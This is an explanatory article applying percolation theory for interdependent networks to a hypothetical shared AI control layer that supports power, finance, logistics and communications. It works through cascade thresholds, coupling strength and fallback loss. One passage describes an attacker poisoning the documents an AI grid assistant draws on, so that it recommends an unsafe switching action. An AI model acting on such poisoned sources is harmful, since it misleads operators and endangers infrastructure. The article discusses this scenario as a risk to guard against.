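# A shared AI control layer as the hub of interdependent infrastructure networks

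## The hub model and the network terms it uses

Power grids, payment systems, freight networks and telephone networks already depend on one another. A grid operator needs communications to control its substations, and a telephone exchange needs electricity. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Australian research agency CSIRO, describes growing deployment of AI in energy, water, communications, transport, healthcare and finance. If several sectors handed operating decisions to the same AI systems, those systems would become an infrastructure in their own right. Here, an AI control layer is a set of AI systems that make or guide operating decisions in several infrastructures at once.

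The model can be drawn as a star, with the AI layer as the hub network in the centre and power, finance, logistics and communications as the outer networks around it. Arrows run from the AI layer to all four outer networks, because each needs the AI layer's decisions. Arrows also run back from power and communications, because the AI layer needs electricity and connectivity to operate. A hub network is different from a high-degree node, which is a single node with many links. Two networks that depend on each other form a dependency loop. Loops can also be longer, as when AI depends on power, power on communications, and communications on AI. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that controls the water supply used to cool the data centres on which AI runs.

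Percolation theory, a branch of statistical physics and probability, describes how much of a network stays connected after it loses some of its parts. Since 2010 physicists have extended it to networks that depend on each other. Nobody appears to have published a percolation study in which one of those networks is an AI layer. Kolt and colleagues apply the results by analogy, Thapa and colleagues work qualitatively, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cites the founding 2010 paper while sketching how a local disruption might spread from electricity to communications to logistics. Applying the theory to an AI layer therefore means extrapolating from general results, and any numbers it produces are illustrative. Even for the infrastructures that inspired the theory, Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues warn in *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) that these models show possible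 mechanisms but do not give the precise predictions an engineer would want for a particular system.

### Nodes, links and the threshold

A network is a set of nodes joined by links. In a power grid, the nodes might be substations and the links the lines between them. Links like these, which join nodes of the same network and allow it to function, are called connectivity links. A node's degree is the number of connectivity links it has, and k is the average degree. A dependency link joins nodes of different networks and transmits only failure. If the supporting node stops, the node that relies on it stops too. In *Networks formed from interdependent networks*, a review of the field's early results, Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2011) attribute the sudden collapses described below to both kinds of link being present in one system.

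In an invented example, eight data centres numbered 1 to 8 stand in a row, each linked to the next. The seven links have fourteen ends, so the average degree is 14/8, or 1.75. If data centre 2 burns down, data centre 1 is cut off from the rest, while 3 to 8 still form one connected piece. The theory counts only the largest piece as working, so it counts six of the eight.

In a large network, that piece is called the giant component if its share of the nodes does not shrink toward zero as the network grows. The share of nodes left after the initial damage is p (7/8 in the example), and the giant component vanishes when p falls below the threshold p_c. A system with a higher p_c is more fragile because it takes less damage to destroy its giant component.

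The simplest large network to analyse is the Erdős–Rényi random graph, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link. If P is the share of all nodes that end up in the giant component, then

P = p(1 − e^(−kP)).

A node belongs to the giant component if it survives the initial damage, which has probability p, and at least one of its links leads to that component. On average it has kP such links, and in a random graph the chance of having none is e^(−kP), so P = p(1 − e^(−kP)). When P is tiny, the right-hand side is close to pkP, so a solution above zero exists only when pk is greater than 1, which puts the threshold p_c at 1/k. With an average of four links per node, the giant component shrinks smoothly as nodes fail at random and disappears once three quarters of them have failed. Physicists call this a continuous, or second-order, transition.

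### A cascade between two networks

Now suppose that each of the eight data centres draws its power from the substation with the same number, and that each substation gets its switching instructions from that data centre. The substations also form a chain, but in a different order: 5–2–7–3–8–4–6–1. On its own, this chain is as sturdy as the first. Losing substation 2 would cut off substation 5 and leave six working.

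Valdez and colleagues distinguish two failure rules in such a system. The internal rule is that a node fails if it drops out of its own network's giant component, and the external rule is that it fails if its partner in the other network has failed. Applying the rules in turn after the loss of data centre 2 gives the following sequence.

| Step | Network | Fails directly | Cut off from the largest piece | Still working |
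|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data centres | 2 (initial damage) | 1 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 2 | Substations | 1, 2 (no instructions) | 5 | 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 |
| 3 | Data centres | 5 (no power) | 3, 4 | 6, 7, 8 |
| 4 | Substations | 3, 4 (no instructions) | 6, 7, 8, each now alone | none |

The loss of one data centre out of eight has made every node in both chains fail, although either chain by itself would have kept six nodes. The failure keeps spreading because the two chains run in different orders, so neighbours in one are scattered across the other. If both had run from 1 to 8, only nodes 1 and 2 would have failed in each. The review by Gao and colleagues reports that large systems also tend to hold up better when neighbours in one network depend on neighbours in the other.

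### The 2010 result

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, worked out this process for two large random networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes, paired one to one. They removed a randomly chosen fraction 1 − p of the nodes in A, then the partners of those nodes in B, then any nodes in B that had become disconnected as a result, and so on until neither network broke up further. Any nodes that remain form a giant component in both networks at once, meaning that the remaining nodes in A are connected through A's links and their partners are connected through B's.

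For two Erdős–Rényi networks with the same average degree, a node now needs a way into the giant component twice over, so the bracket in the earlier equation appears squared:

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))².

Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues showed in *Robustness of a Network of Networks* (2010) that for n networks connected without loops the exponent is n, which is the starting point for the theory of star-shaped networks of networks. With two networks the exponent is 2, so when P is tiny the right-hand side is about pk²P². This is far smaller than P, so a very small giant component cannot hold together. As p falls, the giant component shrinks to a definite size, after which the equation has no nonzero solution and P jumps to zero. The transition is therefore abrupt, or first-order.

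Buldyrev and colleagues put the threshold at p_c = 2.4554/k, and the share of nodes still working at that point at 1.2564/k. For example, if an AI layer and a power grid were both random graphs with four links per node, and each data centre were paired with one substation, a random loss of about 39 per cent of the data centres would bring down both networks. Just short of that point, about 31 per cent of the nodes would still be working. If its power supply were guaranteed, the same AI layer would keep a giant component until it had lost 75 per cent of its data centres.

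Since p cannot exceed 1, the formula also sets a minimum average degree. A single random network needs an average degree above 1 to have a giant component, while two fully coupled ones need about 2.455. Gao and colleagues note in their 2010 paper that below 2.455 the coupled system collapses after any finite number of failures. The eight-node toy chains above have an average degree of 1.75, which is between the two values, but they are very small and are not random graphs.

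Valdez and colleagues describe a plateau in cascades near the threshold, during which the giant component loses only a few nodes at each step before its collapse accelerates. They suggest that a small intervention during the plateau could stop the cascade. An operator would first have to recognise the plateau, however, and *The fragility of interdependency*, Vespignani's commentary published alongside the 2010 paper, argued that because interdependent networks fail abruptly, a complete breakdown is harder to anticipate in them than in an isolated network.

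The 2010 paper also found that uneven degrees make randomly coupled networks more vulnerable to random failure, the opposite of their well-known effect in a single network. A single network with a few high-degree nodes and many poorly connected ones withstands random failure very well, because most failures hit unimportant nodes. For a class of scale-free networks (whose degrees follow a power law), p_c is zero. When two such networks are coupled at random, p_c is positive, and for a given average degree it is higher when the degrees are more uneven. This is because a high-degree node in one network may depend on a marginal node in the other and fail with it. An AI layer built around a few very well-connected data centres would have this weakness if its power connections were assigned at random. Engineers can do better than random, and the 2011 review lists pairing nodes of similar degree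 among the ways to make coupled networks more robust.

The coupling strength q is the share of a network's nodes that depend on a node in another given network. Full coupling (q = 1) is the harshest case. The review reports that the collapse becomes continuous instead of abrupt once q drops below a critical value.

### What a node of the AI layer could stand for

The nodes in the AI layer still have to be defined, and the choice matters. The 2010 paper's illustrative map of the 2003 Italian blackout used internet servers and power stations as nodes, and linked each server to the geographically nearest station. In an AI layer, several kinds of component could serve as nodes. Thapa and colleagues list inference services (which run a trained model to answer requests), hardware, cloud providers and update channels among the things an AI system needs to operate.

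A data centre is the closest fit to the theory. It sits in one place, draws power from identifiable substations, has fibre links to other data centres, and can fail alone through a fire or a cooling fault. The fit is weakest for the giant component, because a data centre that has lost contact with the others may still serve customers nearby.

A regional service, meaning everything a provider runs in one part of the world, might be the more natural unit for a bank or a port that buys AI by region. But the network would then have perhaps a few dozen nodes, and the thresholds are exact only for an infinite number. Buldyrev and colleagues simulated networks of 1,000 to 64,000 nodes, and the collapse became more abrupt as the networks grew. A preprint of the same paper, *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009), calculates that the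 range of p in which collapse depends on chance narrows as one over the square root of the number of nodes. With twenty regions that range is wide, so a single value of p_c is of little use to an operator. A region may also have several power feeds, which a single dependency link misrepresents.

The third candidate is a running model instance, one copy of a model answering requests. There could be many thousands of instances, so the network would be large enough. But copies do not usually need each other to work, so it is unclear what the connectivity links would represent. Copies also share weights and updates. Thapa and colleagues point out that when operators use the same model, one upstream compromise can reach many deployments at once. This is a common-mode failure, in which many components fail together because of a shared flaw, update or supplier. In percolation terms, p could fall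 to nearly zero in one step, without a cascade. According to the survey, evidence on how often such failures cross between infrastructures "remains sparse".

So the 2010 result applies most directly to an AI layer made of data centres that lose power or connections, and much less to one made of identical copies that all receive a bad update.

### Assumptions that the evidence can test

Models usually start with random initial damage. Artime, Grassia and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and resilience of complex networks*, treat random removal as a model of errors and breakdowns, and deliberate attack as a separate case with different results. A storm disables neighbours together and a faulty update disables copies together, so neither is random in this sense. Mahabadi, Varga and Dolan (2021), in *Network Properties for Robust Multilayer Infrastructure Systems*, reviewed 31 percolation studies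 of infrastructure and found that 19 used random damage. Only two of the studies used real data, three examined a star and one examined a loop. Only one gave its links a direction, and only one allowed mismatched pairing, where node A depends on node B but B depends on some node other than A. An AI layer with suppliers would probably combine a star, a loop, directed links and mismatched pairing.

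The standard model also assumes that a node fails as soon as its support fails. *Multilayer network science* (2025), a broad review, calls such "hard failures" rare in practice. Danziger and Barabási (2020), in *Recovery Coupling in Multilayer Networks*, likewise found little convincing evidence of domino-like cascades from one infrastructure to another, and argued that lost support more often slows repairs. A data centre with batteries and generators has a grace period, the time it can keep working without support. Gao and colleagues conclude in their 2011 review that the length of this period does not affect the model's final state. But the basic model leaves out repairs. In a real network, a grace period that outlasts the power cut stops the cascade at that node.

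The last assumption is that only the giant component works. Artime and colleagues describe global connection as a bare minimum that the theory requires of any functioning system. This is reasonable for a communications network, but less obviously true of a grid, where a section with its own generators can sometimes run as an island, or of an AI service that answers local requests from a local machine. The assumption can also miss failures, because a network can stay fully connected while its lines are overloaded or its data centres lack capacity for incoming requests. Vespignani called percolation "a very stylized model" because most physical and cyber dependencies involve a flow of something.

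## What each infrastructure would need from an AI layer

Much of what AI does today would not create a dependency link, because losing the AI would not stop the node that uses it. A utility that loses its demand-forecasting software for an afternoon still delivers electricity. Before adding an AI layer to the equations, one has to separate these uses from the ones that would create dependency links.

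### Four kinds of dependency

*Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) divides the ways infrastructures depend on each other into four classes. In a physical dependency, one infrastructure needs the material output of another, as a data centre needs electricity. In a cyber dependency, it needs information that arrives over a communications network. A geographic dependency comes from a shared location, where one flood or fire can disable both. Logical dependencies are all the others. The paper's wording, as reproduced by the Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016), likens them to a control schema that ties an agent in one infrastructure to an agent in another with no physical, cyber or geographic connection.

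An AI layer would have all four classes of dependency. Most of the outer networks' dependencies on it would be cyber, because it supplies decisions. Its own dependency on power would be physical, and a data centre beside the substation that feeds it would add a geographic one. If a regulator ordered every bank to switch off a particular model, the banks would lose it through a logical dependency, even though every cable and server still worked. The classes are "not mutually exclusive", according to a passage that Penn State World Campus uses for teaching, so one pair of infrastructures can have several at once.

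These classes describe what passes between two infrastructures but don't measure how bad its absence would be. Petit and Lewis (2015), of Argonne National Laboratory, quote the 2001 definition of a dependency as a link between two infrastructures in which the condition of one "influences or is reliant upon" that of the other. When the dependency runs both ways, it is called an interdependency. Influence alone meets the definition of a dependency, whereas percolation theory counts only dependencies that cause outright failure. Many real dependencies on AI will therefore meet the 2001 definition but add nothing to the coupling strength q.

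### What happens when the AI stops

For the model, it is more useful to sort uses of AI by whether a fallback exists when the AI goes down, how soon harm begins, and whether staff can still run the system by hand.

Real-time control, in which the AI acts directly on equipment or transactions without anyone approving each step, is the most demanding use. Harm can begin within seconds, too fast for a person to take over unless an automatic system keeps things stable in the meantime. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by nine security agencies from seven countries and led by the US agency CISA, addresses this case for the computers that monitor or run physical equipment. It advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and to make sure that any process using AI can revert to conventional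 automation or manual operation. It also cautions that when AI directly influences control, trouble can escalate before operators notice.

Operators have more time to respond when AI used for scheduling and optimisation fails. If the AI that decides which generators will run tomorrow or which lorry goes to which depot stops working, they can keep using the last schedule, though it becomes less suitable by the hour. Older software can usually produce a replacement, but a poorer one. Failures in maintenance planning take even longer to matter. CISA and its partners give the example of a fictional system that detects likely generator failures 30 days ahead. Losing it for a day would have almost no effect on the operator, but after several months the unexpected breakdowns it was bought to prevent would return.

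Monitoring is harder to place. When an AI that filters alarms stops, no equipment stops with it, and the effect depends on conditions at the time. Kroposki (2025), in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a set of slides from a US national laboratory, notes that even regular weather can set off many alarms in a control room. CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers, ran a working group on machine learning in grid operation from 2022 to 2024, and its report discusses data overload and the growing mental load on operators. An operator can read the unfiltered alarms on a calm day but may be unable to in a storm. An average value of q would therefore hide the fact that the dependency is almost zero on most days and considerable on the worst ones.

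The mildest class is advice to a human operator. If an assistant that answers questions about procedures goes offline, the operator opens the manual.

A low q for advice accounts only for outages, not for wrong advice. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid company whose AI assistant draws on manuals, incident tickets and supplier notes. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and a tired operator under time pressure accepts it. No outage has occurred, so nobody turns to the fallback. Percolation models have only working and failed nodes, so they cannot represent an assistant that keeps running but gives wrong advice.

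### Turning the classes into model inputs

A node should count toward q if it relies on the AI layer for an essential function, no fallback works, and harm begins before the AI layer is working again. The last condition makes q depend on the length of the outage, which the standard equations do not include.

In a hypothetical grid of 1,000 substations, a shared AI layer controls voltage in real time at 300. If conventional controllers can take over at 270 of those, the other 30 depend on the AI, and q is 0.03. If they can take over at only 180, 120 depend on it, and q is 0.12. With no fallback at any of them, q is 0.3. The AI controls the same number of substations in all three cases, so AI adoption figures are not a substitute for q.

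A node supported by several suppliers fails only if all of them fail. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 per cent of the AI layer's nodes fail at random. An outer node then fails with probability 0.4 if it has one support, 0.16 if it has two independent supports, and 0.064 if it has three. These figures do not hold if the supports can fail together. For example, two model vendors that rent space in the same data centre count as one support when its power fails. A second supplier also has to be ready to take over, because if switching takes a month, it cannot help during a one-day outage.

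The model represents harm that develops slowly as a grace period, so a node that can run for twelve hours on its last schedule keeps working through an eight-hour outage.

Where the model runs also affects whether it depends on the hub. A small model on a chip inside a substation controller needs no distant data centre, so it has no dependency link to the hub network (though identical copies can still share a flaw). CISA and its partners map uses of AI onto the Purdue Model, a standard ranking of industrial systems from sensors at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Predictive machine learning typically sits at levels 0 to 3. At level 1, some modern controllers run lightweight pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold equipment in a known safe state. Large language models typically sit at levels 4 and 5, perhaps working on data exported from the plant.

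This pattern is reassuring for the hub model because the uses in which harm comes fastest tend to rely on small local models, while the large general models that many sectors could share mostly do office work. However, the agencies' list mixes established uses with potential ones, so it is a guide to usual practice and not a count. The agencies also note that the pattern could break down because some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to function. A utility could acquire a dependency link just by replacing an old controller with a new one. The agencies tell buyers to ask whether a product can run on site without continuous access to the vendor's cloud, and to specify conditions under which the operator can disable its AI features.

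The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology, because the models can produce plausible falsehoods. They state that this guidance imposes no requirements.

### Power

Kroposki notes that energy companies have used AI for decades, but that language models and other generative systems are new to the sector.

Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of trade reporting, includes a partnership between Google and Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, for AI-driven forecasting. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, a commentary in a homeland-security magazine, adds balancing loads and detecting odd behaviour on the grid. Sharma and Pursiainen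 (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, describe growing use of embodied AI (AI that senses and acts through a machine such as a robot or drone) to monitor critical infrastructure.

Most of this work is scheduling or monitoring. A grid operator, for example, uses a demand forecast to decide hours ahead how many power stations to have ready. Without the AI, the operator can fall back on older statistical methods and hold more generating capacity in reserve, which costs money but maintains the electricity supply.

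Control-room uses of AI come closer to real time. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, describes decision-support systems that can give operators recommendations as conditions change. A person still decides, and in North America that person is certified by NERC, the continent's grid-reliability body. These systems therefore count as advice, provided that operators could reach a sound decision without them in the time available. That condition will be harder to meet if a grid becomes too complicated to run at its usual margins without software.

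ERCOT reports that these techniques have improved real-time decisions and demand response, in which customers shift their consumption to help the grid. More accurate forecasts and earlier repairs mean fewer initial failures, so in percolation terms AI could raise p at the same time as it raises q. Accepting a little more coupling might be reasonable for a grid that suffers half as many ordinary breakdowns. However, the trade is worse than it looks if the gains come on ordinary days and the coupling takes effect in a crisis.

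Uneven results, and results that nobody can audit, also constrain broader deployment, according to Wilden, who quotes an expert saying that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done. These problems keep q down for now. The lack of an audit trail would also slow recovery after a fault, because engineers who cannot trace a bad decision cannot easily tell when it is safe to switch the system back on. State officials have begun to look at reliance itself. According to Utility Dive, an audit of utilities' AI use in New York cited risk in "growing dependency".

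The Google partnership shows how a shared layer could form without anyone planning it. Google is also one of the main cloud suppliers to banks, so if many utilities made similar purchases, a grid operator and a payment processor could end up depending on the same company.

### Finance

Financial regulators have come closest to measuring supplier concentration. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. The Board concluded in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) that banks and other financial firms were adopting generative AI cautiously and that its use in critical functions appeared limited so far.

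The most detailed figures come from a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which the Board summarises. Third parties implemented 33 per cent of the firms' AI use cases, up from 17 per cent in 2022. The firms rated only about 16 per cent of those third-party systems as highly material, which works out to about 5 per cent of all use cases.

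That 5 per cent is a share of use cases, while q is a share of nodes, which in this sector might be firms, so the figure is compatible with very different values of q. If a typical firm had twenty use cases, 5 per cent would come to about one per firm. If that one had no fallback, nearly every firm would depend on an outside AI supplier, and q would be close to 1. But a highly material system may well have a fallback, in which case q could be close to zero.

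The British firms named their top three providers of cloud services, models and data. The three leading cloud companies accounted for about three quarters of cloud usage, and the three leading model companies for 44 per cent of the model providers named, up from 18 per cent in 2022. The model figure is a share of mentions, so it measures how often firms rely on the same companies, not how much work those companies do. Both figures are two years old.

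The Board divides the supply chain for generative AI into five layers: chips, computing infrastructure, training data, pre-trained models and applications. It finds chips the most concentrated, but the cloud layer probably matters more for a cascade. A chip maker that stopped production would delay expansion and repairs, but chips already in data centres would keep working. If a cloud company went down, its customers' models would stop immediately, including models from rival vendors. The number of AI services that can fail independently is therefore closer to the number of clouds than to the number of model brands. Vertical integration reduces it further, because the large technology companies increasingly sell cloud, model and tools as a bundle that is expensive to leave.

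Firms can reduce their dependence on an AI supplier. A bank, for example, can run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on its own machines. Japanese firms told their regulator that they use open-source options partly to limit their reliance on particular suppliers. However, the Financial Stability Board credits well-resourced third parties with improving firms' cyber and operational resilience. A small bank's server room probably fails more often than a major cloud region, but its failure doesn't disrupt other firms at the same time.

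Swiss data again show that firms can adopt AI widely without depending on it heavily. In a 2024 survey by the Swiss financial regulator, more than 90 per cent of the firms that used AI were using generative chatbots from AI companies, and many smaller institutions obtained all their AI applications from outside. Staff mostly use a chatbot for advice, and can write their own emails if it is unavailable for a day.

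Automatic fraud screening is closer to real-time control. A bank whose screening system goes down must pass payments unchecked, hold them, or use simpler rules that catch less fraud and block more honest customers. The bank can stay open if those rules are in working order; otherwise it must choose between large losses and halting payments.

The Board lists four considerations for regulators who assess an AI supplier: criticality, concentration, substitutability and systemic relevance. The first three have close counterparts in the hub model. A service is critical if losing it could seriously impair a firm's viability or essential operations, so criticality is close to the existence of a dependency link. Concentration corresponds to the number of supports. Substitutability includes the time it takes to switch suppliers, which can be compared with the grace period. The Board assesses systemic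 relevance from these three and from how recoverable the service is, to judge whether a failure could affect several firms or the wider financial system. Regulators have made little progress on the considerations that would determine q. Only a few authorities in the survey appeared to focus on how critical AI services are, and the Board saw little evidence that any were studying substitutability in depth.

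### Logistics and communications

For logistics and communications, the analysis has to rely more on the classes. HSToday describes transport systems that use AI to coordinate traffic and predict disruptions. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, December 2026), counts safer transport and real-time supply-chain analytics among the benefits already visible, and says AI is becoming essential to protecting communications networks.

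Supply-chain analytics is advice if a person acts on it and scheduling if a system places the orders itself. If an AI layer that sequences a port's cranes and lorries stops, the current plan stays good for some hours. After that, containers pile up in the wrong places, and each one slows the next move. Planners who know the yard can keep it going at a reduced rate. Traffic signals tolerate the loss of the AI even better than the port does, as long as their local controllers hold fixed timings they can return to.

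In communications, a telephone network still carries calls while its AI-based attack detection is down, so this use is monitoring. The outage is dangerous only if an attack arrives during it, which an attacker could arrange. By contrast, a network that let a remote AI layer route its traffic minute by minute could not carry messages without the AI, and the AI could not receive its data without the network. An operator could avoid this mutual dependence by keeping a set of routing rules on its own equipment.

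### Losing the fallback

The Carnegie paper starts from the mutual dependence between AI and infrastructure. AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid and other infrastructure, and it needs power, water, data centres and telecommunications to run.

Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human labour gradually, which would deepen reliance on it and leave fewer opportunities for anyone to intervene in real time or to reverse course. This can raise q. Suppose that in the invented grid the fallback at 270 of the 300 AI-controlled substations is a trained crew instead of a conventional controller. If the crews retire and the company does not replace them, q rises from 0.03 to 0.3, even though the company has installed no additional AI and a map of its cables and contracts would look the same.

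Staff who remain can still lose their skills. CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause personnel to lose the manual skills they would need if the AI failed, and that operators may miss safety-critical information if the AI misses it. They recommend training people to check the AI against other evidence, such as voltage readings or their own senses. Keeping a person in the decision loop also helps that person stay in practice.

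It is debatable how much weight this deserves. The agencies describe skill loss as a risk but give no rate for it, and the displacement of staff is a forecast. Conventional automation does not lose skill through disuse, so a company that falls back on older controllers is less exposed than one that falls back on people. Companies can also hold drills to keep staff in practice. But every fallback costs money, and saving money is one of the main reasons to bring in AI. An operator that keeps full crews and a parallel control system gives up much of that saving. Unless a regulator or an insurer requires the spare capacity, managers will be under pressure to cut it after a few years without an outage.

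Pendleton and colleagues make a similar argument from history. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats since. They want safeguards now, before adding them becomes too costly or impractical. They describe AI as nearly essential, which goes further than the evidence from finance in 2024 and 2025 or Wilden's account of power companies in October 2026. The two are consistent if dependence is still low but rising. In that case, q is partly a choice, and it is easiest to influence before the older systems are gone.

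### Estimates of q

No map yet shows q. *The Invisible Backbone*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the US AI sector lacks asset mapping and the formal coordination that comes with recognition as critical infrastructure. Even companies don't know about some of their own AI use. The survey by Thapa and colleagues includes "shadow AI", which staff use without approval or documentation for tasks such as troubleshooting.

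The values below are therefore judgements, based on applying the questions about fallback, speed of harm and manual operation to each use. Here q is the share of a sector's nodes that would stop their core work if the whole shared AI layer were down for one day. The last column assumes that most of the sector has adopted the use and that the fallbacks have lapsed. Automatic fraud screening has the highest current q because it acts on payments without waiting for a person and many small firms buy their AI from outside suppliers. The values for logistics and communications are the least certain because they are based on descriptions of use rather than survey counts. Rows within a sector overlap, so their values can't be summed.

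| Sector | Use of AI | Class | Plausible q in 2026 (judgement) | Plausible q if use spreads and fallbacks lapse (judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Demand forecasts and maintenance priorities | Scheduling and optimisation | Near 0 | 0.05–0.1 |
| Power | Alarm filtering and anomaly detection | Monitoring and alarms | Near 0; up to 0.05 in a storm | 0.1–0.3 |
| Power | Recommendations to control-room staff | Advice | Near 0 | 0.05–0.2 |
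| Power | Controllers whose built-in AI needs a vendor's cloud | Real-time control | Below 0.02 | 0.2–0.5 |
| Finance | Chatbots for staff | Advice | Near 0 | Below 0.1 |
| Finance | Automatic fraud screening | Real-time control | 0.02–0.1 | 0.3–0.6 |
| Logistics | Sequencing of port and lorry movements | Scheduling and optimisation | 0.01–0.05 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Logistics | Supply-chain analytics for planners | Advice | Near 0 | 0.05–0.2 |
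| Communications | Attack detection | Monitoring and alarms | Near 0 | 0.05–0.2 |
| Communications | Traffic routing by a remote AI layer | Real-time control | Near 0 | 0.3–0.6 |

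## Theory: one central network supporting several others

Percolation theory can turn estimates of q into a threshold. The star is simplest to solve when q = 1 throughout, though this assumes that sectors depend on AI far more than any does today. Gao and colleagues solved this case in their 2010 paper, and their solution makes the partly coupled star easier to understand.

### The law for full coupling

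The model has n random networks, each with average degree k. Every node in the hub network has exactly one partner in each outer network. With four outer networks, a data centre might be grouped with one substation, one bank, one depot and one telephone exchange. If any member of the group fails, the others fail too. A random failure removes a share 1 − p of the hub's nodes, and P is the share of groups still working when the cascade ends.

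For a group to work, its hub node must survive the initial damage, and each member must have at least one link, inside its own network, to a member of another working group. As in a single random network, the chance of having such a link is 1 − e^(−kP). The networks are wired independently of each other, so the chances for the n members multiply:

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))^n.

Gao and colleagues proved the law by induction. They attached one more network to a system of n − 1 networks for which the law already held, then traced the failures back and forth between the two until they stopped. Because the new network's wiring is unrelated to the rest, each pass has the same effect as removing more nodes at random. Once the failures stop, the new network adds one more factor of 1 − e^(−kP) to the law.

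Nothing in this argument depends on which networks are next to each other. In a star, the data centre is linked directly to its four partners. In a chain, it might be linked only to the substation, the substation to the bank, and so on. The same five nodes form a group either way, and the failure of one eventually brings down the other four. A star, a chain and a branching tree of five networks therefore have the same threshold, and it makes no difference which of the five suffers the initial damage. (A loop could tie a node to a second node in its own network, and the argument would fail.)

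The shape does affect the timing. Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues simulated all three shapes in *Robustness of a Tree-like Network of Interdependent Networks* (2011), using five networks of 100,000 nodes each, five links per node and p = 0.85. The giant component shrank differently in each shape but ended at the same size, about 76 per cent of the nodes according to the formula. In a star, damage to the hub reaches every outer network in one step. In a chain damaged at one end, it takes four steps to reach the other end. Operators of a star would therefore have less time to disconnect networks before the damage reached them.

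### Five links per node

At the threshold, the two sides of the equation only just meet. If u = kP is the average number of links that a node has to working groups, this happens when

e^u = 1 + nu.

The surviving share at that point is P = u/k, and the threshold is p_c = P/(1 − e^(−u))^n. For five networks, u is about 2.66, so with five links per node, P = 2.66/5 ≈ 0.53 and p_c ≈ 0.53/0.70 ≈ 0.76. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of networks.

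| Networks, including the hub | p_c when k = 5 | Share of the hub that can fail first | P just above the threshold | Minimum average degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 80% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 51% | 0.25 | 2.46 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 38% | 0.38 | 3.09 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 30% | 0.47 | 3.51 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 24% | 0.53 | 3.82 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 5% | 0.72 | 4.75 |

A hub that could lose 80 per cent of its nodes if it stood alone can lose only 24 per cent when it has four outer networks. Adding networks also makes the collapse more abrupt. At p = 0.77, about 58 per cent of the nodes in all five networks still work, but at p = 0.76 none do.

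For five networks p_c is 3.82/k, so the minimum average degree is 3.82. With four links per node, the hub can lose only between 4 and 5 per cent of its nodes, compared with 39 per cent when it has a single outer network. The minimum degree rises slowly, roughly as the logarithm of the number of networks. With twelve outer networks, it would exceed five links per node.

These figures are for damage that begins in one network. *Percolation in networks of networks with random matching of nodes* (Bianconi and Dorogovtsev, 2014) models the case where every network loses a random share 1 − p of its nodes at the start, which replaces p in the law with p^n. Five networks with five links per node then collapse once each has lost about 5 per cent of its nodes. A region-wide storm would be closer to this case than to a fault inside the AI layer, though its damage would not be random.

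Random graphs also make the system look weaker than a planned one would be. Some of their nodes have only one link, and if the neighbor at the other end fails, the node is cut off along with its whole group. The 2011 tree paper compared them with random regular networks, in which every node has the same number of links. With five links per node and five networks, p_c falls from 0.76 to 0.60. The minimum degree also disappears, since any number of links above two gives a system that can withstand some damage. An engineer could get part of this benefit by making sure that no important site depended on a single link. The same paper found that networks with a much higher average degree than the rest have little effect on the system's robustness. If two of the four outer networks were very densely connected, the star would behave almost like one with three networks instead of five.

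### A partly coupled star

Dong, Tian and colleagues (2013), in *Robustness of Network of Networks with Interdependent and Interconnected links*, solved the star for any coupling strength. In their model a share q of each outer network's nodes depend on a hub node, and a share q of the hub's nodes depend on a node in each outer network. They also allowed connectivity links between networks. Without those links, and with initial damage only to the hub, the surviving share of the hub (P₁) and of each outer network (P₂) satisfy

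P₁ = p(1 − e^(−kP₁))(1 − q e^(−kP₂))^(n−1)

P₂ = (1 − e^(−kP₂))[1 − q + pq(1 − e^(−kP₁))(1 − q e^(−kP₂))^(n−2)].

The term e^(−kP₂) is the chance that an outer node has no link to its own giant component. A hub node depends on a node in a given outer network with probability q, so it escapes harm from that network with probability 1 − q e^(−kP₂), and it must escape harm from all n − 1 outer networks. An outer node is autonomous with probability 1 − q. Otherwise it depends on a hub node, which must have survived the initial damage, be connected, and have escaped harm from the other n − 2 outer networks. Setting q = 1 makes the two shares equal and recovers the law for full coupling.

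When q is below 1, a network's robustness depends on its position. The hub is directly exposed to failures in every outer network. A node in one outer network is exposed to failures in another only if it depends on a hub node that also depends on that other network, and the chance of both is q². Dong and colleagues found that, for a fixed q, the hub becomes less robust as the number of networks grows. With k = 5 and q = 0.5, their equations give the hub a threshold of 0.21 with one outer network, 0.25 with four and 0.33 with nine. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) reports a similar weakness in stars made of lattices, where the central lattice collapses first because it depends on all the others.

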